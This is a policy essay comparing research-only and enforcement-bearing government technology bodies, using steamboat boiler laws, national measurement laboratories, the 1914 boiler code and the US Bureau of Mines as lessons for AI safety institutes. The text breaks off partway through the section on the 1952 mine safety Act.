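# Research, Standards and Enforcement in Government Technology Agencies: Lessons from Steam Boilers to AI

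## What a government technology body can be asked to do

Governments that face a new and dangerous technology often set up an organisation to deal with it. Some of these organisations only run laboratories, publish measurements and recommend good practice, and no firm has to obey them. Others write binding rules and punish people who break them, and a few have also had to help the same industry grow. Governments have been deciding which of these jobs to combine since at least the 1830s, when boilers were exploding on American steamboats. The AI safety institutes of the 2020s are a recent example of the research-only design. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, which work on research, standards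 and cooperation. The question is whether a body that can only study and advise makes a technology safer, and what a government gains or loses by giving it power over firms.

### Nine functions

A single body may perform one of the functions below or nearly all of them.

| Function | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Produces knowledge about a technology through its own laboratories, tests or investigations | Government chemists burn mattresses to learn which fillings give off poisonous smoke |
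| Research funding | Pays others to produce that knowledge | A ministry pays a university to study battery fires |
| Measurement standard | Maintains an agreed unit, reference material or test method, so that different people get comparable results | A national laboratory keeps the reference mass behind every shop scale |
| Voluntary standard | Publishes a specification or practice that firms may legally ignore | An engineers' society recommends a spacing for ladder rungs |
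| Mandatory standard | Sets a specification or limit that the law requires people to meet | A regulation caps the lead in paint |
| Access power | Enters premises, obtains information or tests a product by legal right, but cannot order changes | An official takes samples from a dairy but cannot stop its sales |
| Enforcement | Licenses, orders changes, fines, closes or prohibits | An inspector shuts a restaurant kitchen |
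| Promotion | Helps an industry grow, as an official duty | A trade office finds foreign buyers for the country's tractors |
| Accident investigation | Establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, usually without punishing anyone | A board raises a sunken ferry and reports why it capsized |

The boundaries between these functions are not always clear. Research funding becomes a means of control when a grant carries safety conditions, because a laboratory that breaks them can lose its funding. The word "standard" is especially confusing because it can refer to a unit such as the kilogram, a recommended spacing for ladder rungs or a legal limit on lead, and of these only the limit on lead is binding.

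A voluntary standard can also become law, with its text unchanged, when a regulator cites it in a regulation. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, gives the example of the National Electrical Code, a private wiring code that the federal regulator of workplace safety adopted in this way. American policy favours this practice. Under OMB's *Circular A-119*, a directive from the White House budget office, federal agencies should rely as little as possible on standards unique to government where an existing one would meet their objective. Congress put the policy into statute with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996.

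Two more terms are common in debates about how to divide these functions. An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and regulate its safety. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Each can occur without the other, though critics often blame capture on a dual mandate. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how agencies' design affects their performance, found little systematic evidence for some commentators' claim that fees cause capture. Many regulators are funded partly by fees from the firms they oversee. A research institute with no powers can also favour industry, because it needs firms' goodwill to get access to their products. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that the AI institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

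### From a burst tank to an inspector's order

In a hypothetical country, workshops store compressed air in steel tanks, and several tanks burst every year. A government laboratory buys forty of the tanks and fills them with water, because water releases far less energy than air when a tank bursts. It then raises the pressure until they fail. Most fail at about four times their normal working pressure, but tanks with one kind of weld fail at only 1.3 times.

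Other people now need a way to find the bad welds without destroying every tank. The laboratory writes a test method in which the tester fills the tank with water, holds it at 1.5 times working pressure for ten minutes, and looks for leaks or swelling. The laboratory also specifies how accurate the pressure gauge must be, because a maker whose gauge reads 20 per cent too high would really be testing at 1.25 times working pressure, and would pass all the bad tanks.

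A committee of makers, buyers, insurers and engineers puts the test into a voluntary code. Some makers adopt it at once because insurers refuse to cover tanks that have not passed. If enough insurers do this, the country may never need a law. If too few do, and a third of makers carry on as before, the legislature makes the test compulsory. Inspectors then visit workshops, repeat the test on a sample of tanks and order any that fail out of service.

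This can stall at almost any stage. Makers may keep their records of burst tanks to themselves, and a laboratory without access power cannot compel them to share. The makers on the committee may vote down a test that would condemn half their stock, or weaken it to 1.1 times working pressure, which the bad welds can withstand. The legislature may be busy with something else. Or the law may pass but change very little because there are too few inspectors. Three inspectors who each test ten tanks a day, 200 days a year, can test 6,000 tanks a year, so in a country with 60,000 tanks, each would be tested once every ten years.

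Information also has to go back to the laboratory. Inspectors see thousands of tanks in ordinary use and accident investigators see the ones that burst, while laboratory staff see only those they buy or are brought. If the three groups work for different organisations, somebody has to make sure that the inspectors' records reach the laboratory.

### Arguments for keeping science apart from enforcement

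A tank maker that notices cracks in its own stock may learn the cause at little risk from a laboratory that can only give advice, but may lose its licence if it asks an inspector. Firms will therefore probably share more with a body that cannot punish them, provided they believe it will not pass their files to the inspector. This applies mainly to firms that want to know what is wrong. A maker that already knows its tanks are bad has little reason to tell anyone, so a government body needs a legal right of access to get that evidence.

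Separation may also make findings less suspect. A regulator that has already announced a ban on a weld has a motive to find the weld dangerous, and makers will point this out in court. The National Academies' *Recommendations* of 1983 argued that if economic or political considerations seem to colour a scientific assessment, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy, even when the suspicion is false. A committee of scientific advisers wrote the report after Congress asked how regulators should organise their science. The committee wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between risk assessment (estimating how large a danger is) and risk management (deciding what to do about it). But it declined to recommend separate organisations for the two, and thought that written assessments and independent peer review could protect the distinction.

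A research laboratory may find it easier to hire good people than an inspectorate does, because its scientists can publish and follow interesting results, and they rarely have to appear in court. Pay, equipment and colleagues probably matter as much.

Rules made too early can also shut out better designs. A statute that demands iron plate half an inch thick would keep out a thinner steel tank that is stronger. Regulating the result partly solves this. A rule that a tank must hold 1.5 times its working pressure leaves the maker free to choose the metal, and article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* commits governments to prefer performance requirements to design requirements wherever appropriate. But a performance rule needs a test that tracks the real danger, and early in a technology's life nobody may have one. This is a good reason to do the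 research before writing the rules, but a much weaker reason to keep the researchers and the rule-makers in separate organisations once the test exists.

### Arguments for joining them

A regulator with no scientists of its own cannot tell a good study from a bad one. The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the same committee's chapter on structure, reported this as a central objection to moving assessment outside the agencies, because each agency would still need scientists from many disciplines to interpret the results and use them correctly. The agency would also need to keep going back to the assessors with questions. For example, a regulator considering a ban on a type of weld may decide that a lower working pressure would be enough, and then need a new estimate for that option. An outside institute has its own agenda and timetable, and the committee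 observed delays and mismatched priorities where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations.

The committee also doubted that moving the scientists to a separate organisation would keep policy out of the science. When data are lacking, someone has to choose how cautious an assumption to make, and that is partly a policy choice. Separation gives that choice to the other organisation, which then has to answer for it politically.

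A blunter objection is that people may ignore research from a body with no formal power. A laboratory could publish its finding about welds every year, only for the committee to vote it down each time. Carrigan and Poole describe one intermediate arrangement from American wildlife law, under which an agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing something that might harm an endangered species, and the Service gives its opinion on the harm. A tank laboratory could have a similar right to be consulted before anyone licensed a new design, without issuing licences itself.

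Statistics on American agencies seem at first to strongly support separating regulation from other functions. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) notes that scholars and practitioners agree that multiple mandates breed dysfunction, but that less is known about how. Carrigan's earlier work, summarised by Carrigan and Poole, found that regulators that also run other kinds of programme are worse on average at meeting their goals than either agencies that mainly regulate or agencies with no important regulatory role. Staff surveys offer a partial explanation, since people in the mixed agencies are less clear about how their jobs relate to the agency's goals. Related research suggests that staff with several goals come to favour whichever is easiest to measure.

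But this evidence covers agencies that combine regulation with any other kind of programme, such as managing public land or collecting taxes, and doesn't isolate those that combine it with research. The difference matters because promoting an industry conflicts with restraining it, whereas testing tanks and inspecting them mostly help each other. Carrigan and Poole note that tasks which help each other generally belong in the same organisation. Someone who opposes dual mandates can therefore still want the laboratory and the inspectors in the same agency.

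### What evidence would favour each side

Separation would look better if firms gave a powerless laboratory information that they withheld from regulators, and if they stopped once the laboratory gained the power to punish them. It would also help to see makers adopting the laboratory's advice in large numbers with no law in prospect. (If a law is in prospect, they may be adopting the advice to head it off, and enforcement deserves some of the credit.)

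Evidence for joining research and enforcement in one body would include sound findings that went unused for years until someone got the power to act on them, or accident rates that stayed flat under advice alone and fell once inspection began. It would also include regulators that wrote rules more slowly, or wrote worse ones, after losing their scientists. A single disaster under a research-only body is weak evidence, because inspectors might have missed the fault too.

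Direct comparisons of different structures are scarce. The National Academies committee looked at several American arrangements, from fully integrated offices to outside institutes, and could not show that any one structure produced assessments of better quality or integrity. It acknowledged that it had little data and relied heavily on its members' experience.

### Why single cases are weak evidence

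Researchers don't choose historical cases at random. Bodies that failed in public leave records of inquiries and hearings, while a small laboratory whose advice everyone quietly followed or quietly ignored may leave almost none. Vermeer (2024) is open about how the cases in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* were selected. The study covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, but also because they differ from one another. That is a sensible way to examine those proposals, but it can't show how often a given design works, and Vermeer concludes that none of the four is a perfect analogue.

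Reforms also tend to follow disasters, which can make them look more effective than they are. If tanks kill about 20 people in an ordinary year and 90 in the year that prompts a new law, deaths will probably fall the next year whatever the law contains. The new law usually comes with a bigger budget and a new director, so even when there is a real improvement, it is hard to tell whether the change in structure caused it.

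After a disaster, governments can also misjudge why an agency failed. The US Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore oil drilling and collected the government's oil revenue. The government broke it up soon after the Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010, believing that revenue collection had undermined regulation. According to Carrigan and Poole, later research cast doubt on this, because the two staffs had worked largely apart. The government had created the agency because two predecessors failed to coordinate, losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in revenue, and the reforms under discussion before the spill would have brought its two halves closer together. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) raises similar doubts about the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which commentators had also blamed on regulators with competing missions. A government's decision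 to split an agency after a disaster is good evidence of what people believed at the time, but much weaker evidence of what caused the disaster.

Finally, technology improves even without new laws. If better steel cuts explosions by 5 per cent a year, they fall by 40 per cent in ten years. A law passed at the start of that decade would appear to have caused the whole fall, even if it did nothing. To estimate the law's effect, one needs the trend from before it passed, or a similar country that did not pass one.

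Individual cases are more useful for showing how something happened. Letters, minutes and testimony can establish that makers withheld their records, or that an inspector had no right to enter a workshop, even when the accident figures are too noisy to show an effect. If the same obstacle appears in several cases from different industries and decades, it is less likely to be explained by one agency's history alone.

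## Steamboat boilers and the first national measurement laboratories, 1830–1915

Steamboats opened the Ohio and Mississippi valleys to trade in the 1820s, and many of them blew up. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in *Invention & Technology* magazine, counts 185 explosions on western rivers in the three decades after 1816, compared with 45 in the rest of the United States. Western boats used high-pressure boilers, which were light and cheap but burned a lot of wood. A typical boiler was a long iron cylinder of water with a fire at one end. Two iron tubes, called flues, carried the hot gases through the water. The water kept the flues fairly cool as long as it covered them, but if the level dropped, the bare metal could become red-hot.

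This happened most easily at a landing. On most boats the engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did, but the fire kept burning. Passengers also tended to crowd to one side, which tipped the boat and let water run out of the higher boilers into the lower ones.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. Customs officers sent out questionnaires for the Treasury and got little more cooperation. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs officer who tried repeatedly in 1831 to look over a steamboat in New York harbour, but each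 time the captain was absent or indisposed.

Meanwhile the Franklin Institute, a private society in Philadelphia that promoted applied science, had set up its own committee on explosions but had no money for experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for the experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of tests that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. Historians usually call the award the first federal grant for scientific research.

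Engineers and scientists disagreed about why boilers burst. Some thought that red-hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Witnesses had reported a blue flame just before some explosions. Others blamed electricity. Many blamed low water, but they explained the damage in two ways. One explanation was that water splashing onto red-hot flues turned to steam faster than any valve could release it. The other was that the steam above the water became so hot that any spray thrown into it would flash into more steam. A few engineers thought that an ordinary rise in pressure was enough to make the iron give way.

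Whether a careful engineer should open the safety valve depended on which theory of boiler explosions was correct. Opening the valve lowers the pressure and makes hot water foam. If spray in hot steam caused explosions, opening the valve could set one off, as James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, believed.

The committee built a glass boiler, 14 inches long, so that its members could watch the water, and a larger iron one in a brick furnace. To test the spray theory, they injected water into very hot steam. The pressure fell because the water took heat from the steam, and it fell further when they injected more. They also found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, they gradually raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst. The explosions were as violent as those that rivermen attributed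 to a sudden surge, so a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly.

Low water was still dangerous, but because of hot iron rather than hot steam. Walter Johnson, the committee's principal chemist, dropped red-hot iron into water and measured how much steam it produced. Nine pounds of iron made about one pound of steam. According to Bernhardt, water returning over red-hot flues in a typical boiler could in theory raise the pressure by 906 pounds per square inch, eight times the limit Congress later set.

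Johnson also led a second group that measured the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures, using a machine built for the purpose. Repeated heating and cooling weakened any metal that water did not cover. The committee also criticised gauge cocks, the taps engineers opened to see whether water or steam came out at a given height. Foam could make the water level appear several inches too high.

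The last group of tests concerned a French safety device, an alloy plate meant to melt and release the steam if the boiler got too hot. The committee found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, and what remained no longer melted at the right temperature. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that shielded it from the pressure while still letting heat through.

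The Franklin Institute published its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. The Institute's journal carried the report in instalments, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

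Congress did not act on these recommendations at first. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House resisted it until April, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 120 people.

The resulting Act was the first federal safety regulation in the United States. Federal judges appointed inspectors to examine boilers every six months, but the Act gave them no criteria. The boat's owner paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the work, so he earned the same whether or not he examined the boiler carefully. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without even boarding the boat, and that the law did not punish this. It added that only a pressure test could reveal hidden weaknesses in a boiler, and that inspectors rarely if ever did one because the law did not require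 it.

The Act also relied on the courts. It made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, and exposed crew members to manslaughter charges. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

The Senate committee's report is also evidence of how little the research had spread. The committee still blamed explosions partly on spray flashing into steam when it met overheated steam, a theory the Institute had refuted four years earlier. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts from the Institute's work in a government report, this time with a print run of 10,000.

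Congress replaced most of this system in 1852. The new Act, which took effect in January 1853, created a Steamboat Inspection Service in the Treasury. According to Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992), nine supervising inspectors headed the service. A boiler's working pressure could never exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not hold it shut for extra speed. The government now paid for inspections, a change that western owners had wanted.

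The Act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers, and freight boats stayed under the old rules for many years. The Act also did not cover boilers on land.

### Did the laws reduce deaths?

The main history of this episode is John G. Burke's article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Burke argues that owners' self-interest failed to protect the public, and that mounting deaths and scientists' arguments gradually persuaded Congress to regulate. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested part of this account with new estimates of explosions and traffic on the western rivers. The table adds up their annual figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

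| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before either Act had much time to work | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52, under the first Act | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60, under the second Act | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths per mile fell by more than 60 per cent after the weak Act of 1838 and by about 70 per cent after the strict Act of 1852. But steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the boats' age and crowding, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act.

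The 1852 Act reduced boiler explosions. If explosions had continued to fall at the earlier pace, there would have been about 130 between 1853 and 1860, according to a statistical model, but only 47 occurred. A check for an earlier break in the trend, which treated the law as if it had passed in 1848 or 1850, found no significant drop at either date.

This is good evidence that the second Act worked, but it can't fully separate the law's effect from that of new equipment. Just before 1852, many boats acquired a "doctor", a separately powered pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was stopped. Reliable glass water gauges arrived at about the same time. If the pumps and gauges spread fastest around 1852, they caused some of the drop. But the Act required an adequate water supply, so it may have led boats to adopt the pump sooner.

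Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its regulations did. Their statistics don't show this, because they measured the effect of the laws but not who had read the research or acted on it. For more than a decade, very few people on the rivers had done either. The French already used the hydrostatic test, which Langlois and colleagues consider the most important part of the 1852 Act, and a panel in Philadelphia had recommended it at least twelve years before the Institute's report, so the test did not originate with the Institute. The research may still have helped by discrediting theories under which testing a boiler's strength would have seemed pointless.

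One device that came directly out of the research was installed on boats, but it failed. Bernhardt argues that Bache mainly wanted a device that would respond to heat, because he distrusted the ordinary safety valve. Cadwallader Evans, an inventor who followed Bache's work, developed a "safety guard" in which a melting alloy set off an alarm. After 1852 the Treasury promoted the guard heavily, and the inspectors who made pressure tests effective also spent years enforcing its use. Hundreds of boats had one by 1855. Engineers complained that the alloy was unreliable and called the guards "humbug", and some interfered with them. The Treasury paid for more research on the alloy and had one engineer prosecuted in 1859, but the guard had been abandoned by the early 1860s.

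### Why governments founded measurement laboratories

Bache later ran the Treasury's Office of Weights and Measures, starting in the 1840s. In 1836, the year of the boiler report, Congress had told the Treasury to send every state a set of standard weights and measures, so that a pound in Ohio would match a pound in New York. For most of the century, governments needed little more than this from a measurement office, but electricity changed that. A company that sold electric current needed a meter its customers would trust, and an engineer who ordered cable from two makers needed both to mean the same thing by an ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. Steelmakers needed thermometers that agreed at furnace heat. Few factories or universities could afford to do this measurement work themselves.

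Germany set up the first national measurement laboratory. Werner von Siemens, who had made a fortune from telegraphs and electrical machinery, argued that physicists had too little time for research because universities employed them to teach. He offered the government land near Berlin for a laboratory, and in 1887 the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (Imperial Physical and Technical Institute) opened there, with the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz as its first president. One division did basic physics and the other tested instruments and materials for industry, and each helped the other. For example, physicists measured the light and heat that hot bodies give off, partly to find a better standard for lamps, and Max Planck used their results in 1900 to take the first step towards quantum theory. A separate German commission remained responsible for ordinary shop weights.

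British scientists watched this with some envy and lobbied through the 1890s for a laboratory of their own. The government agreed to fund the National Physical Laboratory, founded in 1900, and left the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to manage it. The laboratory tested instruments and materials and measured physical constants. The Board of Trade remained responsible for the legal standards of weight and length, and local inspectors continued to check shops.

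American instrument makers had been sending some of their best work to Germany for certification. In March 1901, Congress turned the old weights and measures office into the National Bureau of Standards. The founding Act gave the Bureau custody of the national standards and told it to compare other people's standards with them, build new ones where necessary, test measuring instruments and solve problems connected with standards. It could also determine physical constants and the properties of materials if the data mattered to science or industry and nobody else could supply them accurately enough. The Bureau could work for the federal government, states, cities, universities, companies or individuals, and it charged fees to private customers but not to state governments.

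The Act gave the Bureau no power to enter a shop, condemn a scale or fine anyone. Its staff did research, maintained measurement standards and tested what people brought them. Even without power over firms, the Bureau faced a political fight over its test results in 1953.

### Weights and scales

Commercial weighing shows how such a laboratory could still affect daily life. The Bureau compared a state's reference weights with the national standard. The state used them to check the weights its inspectors carried, and an inspector then put a ten-pound weight on a grocer's scale. If the scale read ten pounds four ounces, the grocer was charging customers for 2.5 per cent more than they got. Where state or city law allowed it, the inspector could order the scale out of use, so the Bureau did not need any police powers. A court could trust the result even if the inspector knew no physics, because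 each weight had been compared with a more accurate one.

Many states had weak laws on weights and measures or hardly any inspectors. In 1905 the Bureau began holding a national conference where state officials could agree on model laws and on how large an error to allow. Between 1909 and 1911 its staff tested tens of thousands of scales, weights and measures in shops around the country and found that serious errors were common. The Bureau could not punish shopkeepers, but it could publish the results, and several states passed new laws or appointed more inspectors.

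This division of labour worked partly because the science was settled. Everyone agreed what a pound was, and it was easy to show that a scale was false. The boiler investigators of the 1830s had a harder problem because they first had to find out what the danger was. Shopkeepers' competitors also gained from honest scales. But shoppers in a state without inspectors still got little benefit from an accurate national pound.

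### The boiler code of 1914–15

The steamboat Acts had never covered factory boilers, which went on exploding throughout this period. Insurers were the first to inspect them on a large scale. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had inspected 799,582 boilers by January 1888, according to figures in the trade manual *Steam*, and had found about 93,000 dangerous defects. An insurer could refuse to cover a factory with a bad boiler, but it could not close the factory, and an owner could go without insurance. At the end of the 1890s, American boilers were still exploding about once a day.

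In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write detailed rules for boilers, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced a new problem, because a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next.

In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, appointed a committee to write a single set of boiler rules. Its members included manufacturers, an insurer and engineering professors. Makers and users objected to various drafts at hearings. The society then adopted the code early in 1915, though it is dated 1914.

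The code turned knowledge about materials into a calculation that any inspector could check. For the cylindrical shell of a new boiler, the highest permitted pressure was

P = (T × t × E) / (5 × R)

where T is the strength of the steel in pounds per square inch, t is the thickness of the plate in inches, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, and R is the inside radius in inches. The 5 is a safety factor, meaning that the shell should in theory withstand five times the permitted pressure. For steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a half-inch plate, a joint 80 per cent as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is about 147 pounds per square inch. A finished boiler also had to pass a water test at one and a half times its permitted pressure, the same ratio that Congress had chosen in 1852.

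The society had no authority to enforce these rules. States and cities made them binding by writing the code into law, and government and insurance company inspectors checked that boilers met it. In 1919 the chief inspectors formed a national board so that one state could accept a boiler inspected in another.

Manufacturers had a strong reason to support the code, since one strict set of rules was cheaper to follow than many different ones. Committee members could weaken the code only so far, because a state that found it too lax could pass its own law, like those of Massachusetts and Ohio.

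## The US Bureau of Mines: from research alone to inspection and enforcement, 1910–1996

More than 2,400 people died in American coal mines in each year from 1911 to 1914, while engineers were drafting the boiler code. The federal government had just set up the Bureau of Mines to study these deaths but had given it no power over mines. In 1941 Congress let the Bureau's inspectors enter coal mines without permission, and in 1952 it let them order miners out of the most dangerous ones. In 1969 it made owners liable to penalties for breaking federal safety standards. Because one agency dealt with one industry throughout, its history allows a closer comparison of advice with compulsion than most. The comparison is still difficult because much else changed in coal mining over those sixty years.

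### The explosions of 1907 and the Act of 1910

In December 1907 a series of explosions in Pennsylvania and West Virginia killed more than 600 miners. The worst, at Monongah in West Virginia, killed 362, and no American mining disaster since has killed as many. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin 2010) gives the official count of coal mine deaths that year as 3,242, or 4.8 for every 1,000 miners. By 1910 the rate had fallen to 3.9, still about twice the rate in England or Prussia.

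In 1908, Congress funded the US Geological Survey to investigate the causes of mine explosions. The Survey already had a branch that tested coal, led by the geologist Joseph Holmes. In November 1909, a mine fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 people. *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909* (Aldrich, 1997) attributes the creation of a separate bureau to this fire and the explosions of 1907. Holmes became the bureau's first director.

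In May 1910, Congress passed an Act requiring the Bureau to investigate mining methods, especially those that affected miners' safety, and to publish its findings and recommendations. Section 5 denied the Bureau's staff "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines" in any state.

Several groups had reasons to want this limit. The mine owners' main association, the American Mining Congress, had campaigned for a federal mining agency, and western metal-mining states wanted one too, but for research and better production. The coal states had their own inspectors. Courts also regarded mining as a local activity, outside Congress's power over trade between states. The economic historian Price Fishback found that large coal employers of the period tried to keep regulation narrow and pressed for rules that fell more heavily on miners than on themselves.

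Federal officials do not seem to have fought for a larger role. William Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* traces the reform movement to a few federal officials who took an interest in mine safety before December 1907, and describes the federal role that followed as limited. In 1914 the Bureau endorsed the division of labour as its own policy. It would investigate and publicise, the states would legislate and inspect, and owners would make improvements as soon as someone had shown them to be practical.

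A second Act, in 1913, added efficiency and economic development to the Bureau's purposes. So the Bureau had a duty to help the mining industry decades before it had any power to regulate it.

### Safer explosives and rock dust

Miners used explosives to break coal out of the seam. The usual one, black powder, burned with a long, hot flame that could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. Newer explosives had shorter, cooler flames. Government chemists tested them and put the safest on a list of "permissible" explosives, which first appeared in 1909. In 1912 the Bureau ran more than 10,000 tests and added 32 explosives to the list.

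It was less clear whether coal dust could explode in a mine that contained no methane. Neither a laboratory nor a scale model could reproduce a full dust explosion, so the Bureau built a test mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh. It leased the land from the Pittsburgh Coal Company, which had owned one of the mines that exploded in December 1907. Workers drove two parallel tunnels more than 700 feet into the coal. On 30 October 1911, in front of visitors, the Bureau set off a coal dust explosion there in air free of methane.

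A small methane ignition in a coal mine can start a dust explosion that spreads a long way. The ignition sends a blast of air along the tunnel, which lifts coal dust off the floor, walls and roof. The flame then ignites the dust cloud. As the cloud burns, it expands and drives another blast ahead of it, which lifts more dust.

Rock dusting breaks this sequence. Workers coat the tunnel with powdered limestone or other rock that does not burn. A blast then lifts both kinds of dust together, and the rock particles absorb heat until the flame is too cool to ignite more coal. A later federal rule required at least 65 per cent of the dust to be incombustible. If coal dust were pure fuel, each pound would need nearly two pounds of rock. The real amount is a little lower because coal dust contains some ash and moisture, which count towards the 65 per cent. Mining keeps producing fresh coal dust,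 so workers have to repeat the treatment.

The Bureau's engineers recognised by 1911 that rock dust might help to prevent dust explosions, and by 1922 their tests at Bruceton had confirmed that it did.

### How fast mine owners took the advice

Breslin's figures show how far the practice then spread in underground mines producing bituminous coal, the main American kind.

| Year | Share of mines using rock dust | Share of underground coal from those mines |
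|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| 1940 | 9.1% | 55.7% |
| 1950 | 29.7% | 84.5% |

Large mines adopted rock dusting much sooner than small ones. Even these figures overstate the protection, because many mines used too little dust. *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, a 1942 Russell Sage Foundation study by Edward Wieck, who had been a miner for 25 years, reported that the operators of 481 of some 6,000 bituminous mines claimed to use rock dust in 1940. Only about a tenth of those mines, or about 50 nationwide, used it adequately. Some mines cut coal in three shifts a day, which left only Sundays and idle days for spreading the dust.

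Permissible explosives also spread slowly. They made up at most a tenth of the explosives used in coal mines in 1910, and passed half sometime between 1929 and 1940 (Breslin gives both dates). Black powder remained legal underground until 1966.

Owners adopted roof bolts, long steel rods that clamp the layers of rock above a tunnel into a single strong beam, much faster than rock dust. The Bureau helped one company try them in 1947, then promoted them enthusiastically, and by 1957 more than half of underground bituminous coal came from mines that used them. Rock dust took up to 18 years after the Bruceton results to spread that far. I think money largely explains the difference. Bolts helped production every day because they replaced wooden posts that got in the way of machinery, while rock dust was a weekly expense that helped only if there was an explosion.

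The Bureau also had trouble learning what was happening inside mines, because its engineers could enter only with the owner's permission. In 1932 they wrote 204 confidential reports on safety at mines and other sites. The Bureau gave 84 of these to the operators and published none. Confidentiality may have persuaded some owners to let the engineers in, but it also prevented miners from using the findings to press for improvements.

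Research was also easy to cut. In 1933 the Bureau lost about a third of its staff in nine months and stopped its research on explosives, underground machinery and roof falls, which had killed more miners than explosions had, even in 1907.

### Access and publicity, 1941–1952

The United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, began campaigning for stronger federal action in 1938. A bill to let the Bureau inspect coal mines passed the Senate in January 1940, but its supporters could not get it to a vote in the House. Owners' associations opposed it, as did several governors and heads of state mining departments, who said it would duplicate the states' work. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1941* quotes one opponent as calling "federal policing of coal-mine operations" wrong in principle.

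The Russell Sage Foundation wrote that "dead miners have always been the most powerful influence" in getting mining laws passed. Six major disasters killed 277 miners in 1940, and in 1941 House members introduced two bills. One came from a West Virginia representative who had opposed the earlier bill and whose district had since suffered an explosion. The House passed the other without a recorded vote.

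The Act became law in May 1941. It gave the Bureau the right to enter and inspect coal mines every year, or whenever necessary, and required the Bureau to make its reports public. Owners had to report accidents if the Bureau asked. But inspectors could only recommend changes, and state officials could ignore the recommendations. The Bureau thought it needed 250 inspectors but started with 107, or one for every 56 bituminous mines.

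In the first four and a half years, owners carried out about 200,000 recommendations, or 35 per cent of the total, and left roughly 370,000 undone. The percentage doesn't distinguish cheap recommendations from expensive ones, and owners may well have preferred the cheap ones. Some states, however, changed their laws to match parts of the Bureau's standards.

In 1947 Congress set the first federal safety standards for bituminous coal mines but provided no means of enforcing them, according to *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, a summary by MSHA, the agency that now enforces mine safety law. Inspectors reported violations to the mine owner and the state. The standards expired after a year.

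### Powers to compel, 1952–1969

In December 1951, an explosion killed 119 miners at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort, Illinois. Investigators believed poor rock dusting was partly to blame. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952, which made safety standards mandatory in underground coal mines, including the 65 per cent rule for dust. Inspectors could issue notices of violation and order miners to leave if there was imminent danger. An owner who disobeyed such an order, or kept inspectors out, had to pay a penalty.

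Owners still faced no fine for breaking the safety standards themselves, and mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt until 1966. Even so, the Act quickly changed what owners did. Within a year, more than 1,500 mines had used rock dust for the first time, though the Bureau had been recommending it for some thirty years. More than 1,200 had given up black powder, and more than 2,300 had installed main ventilating fans.

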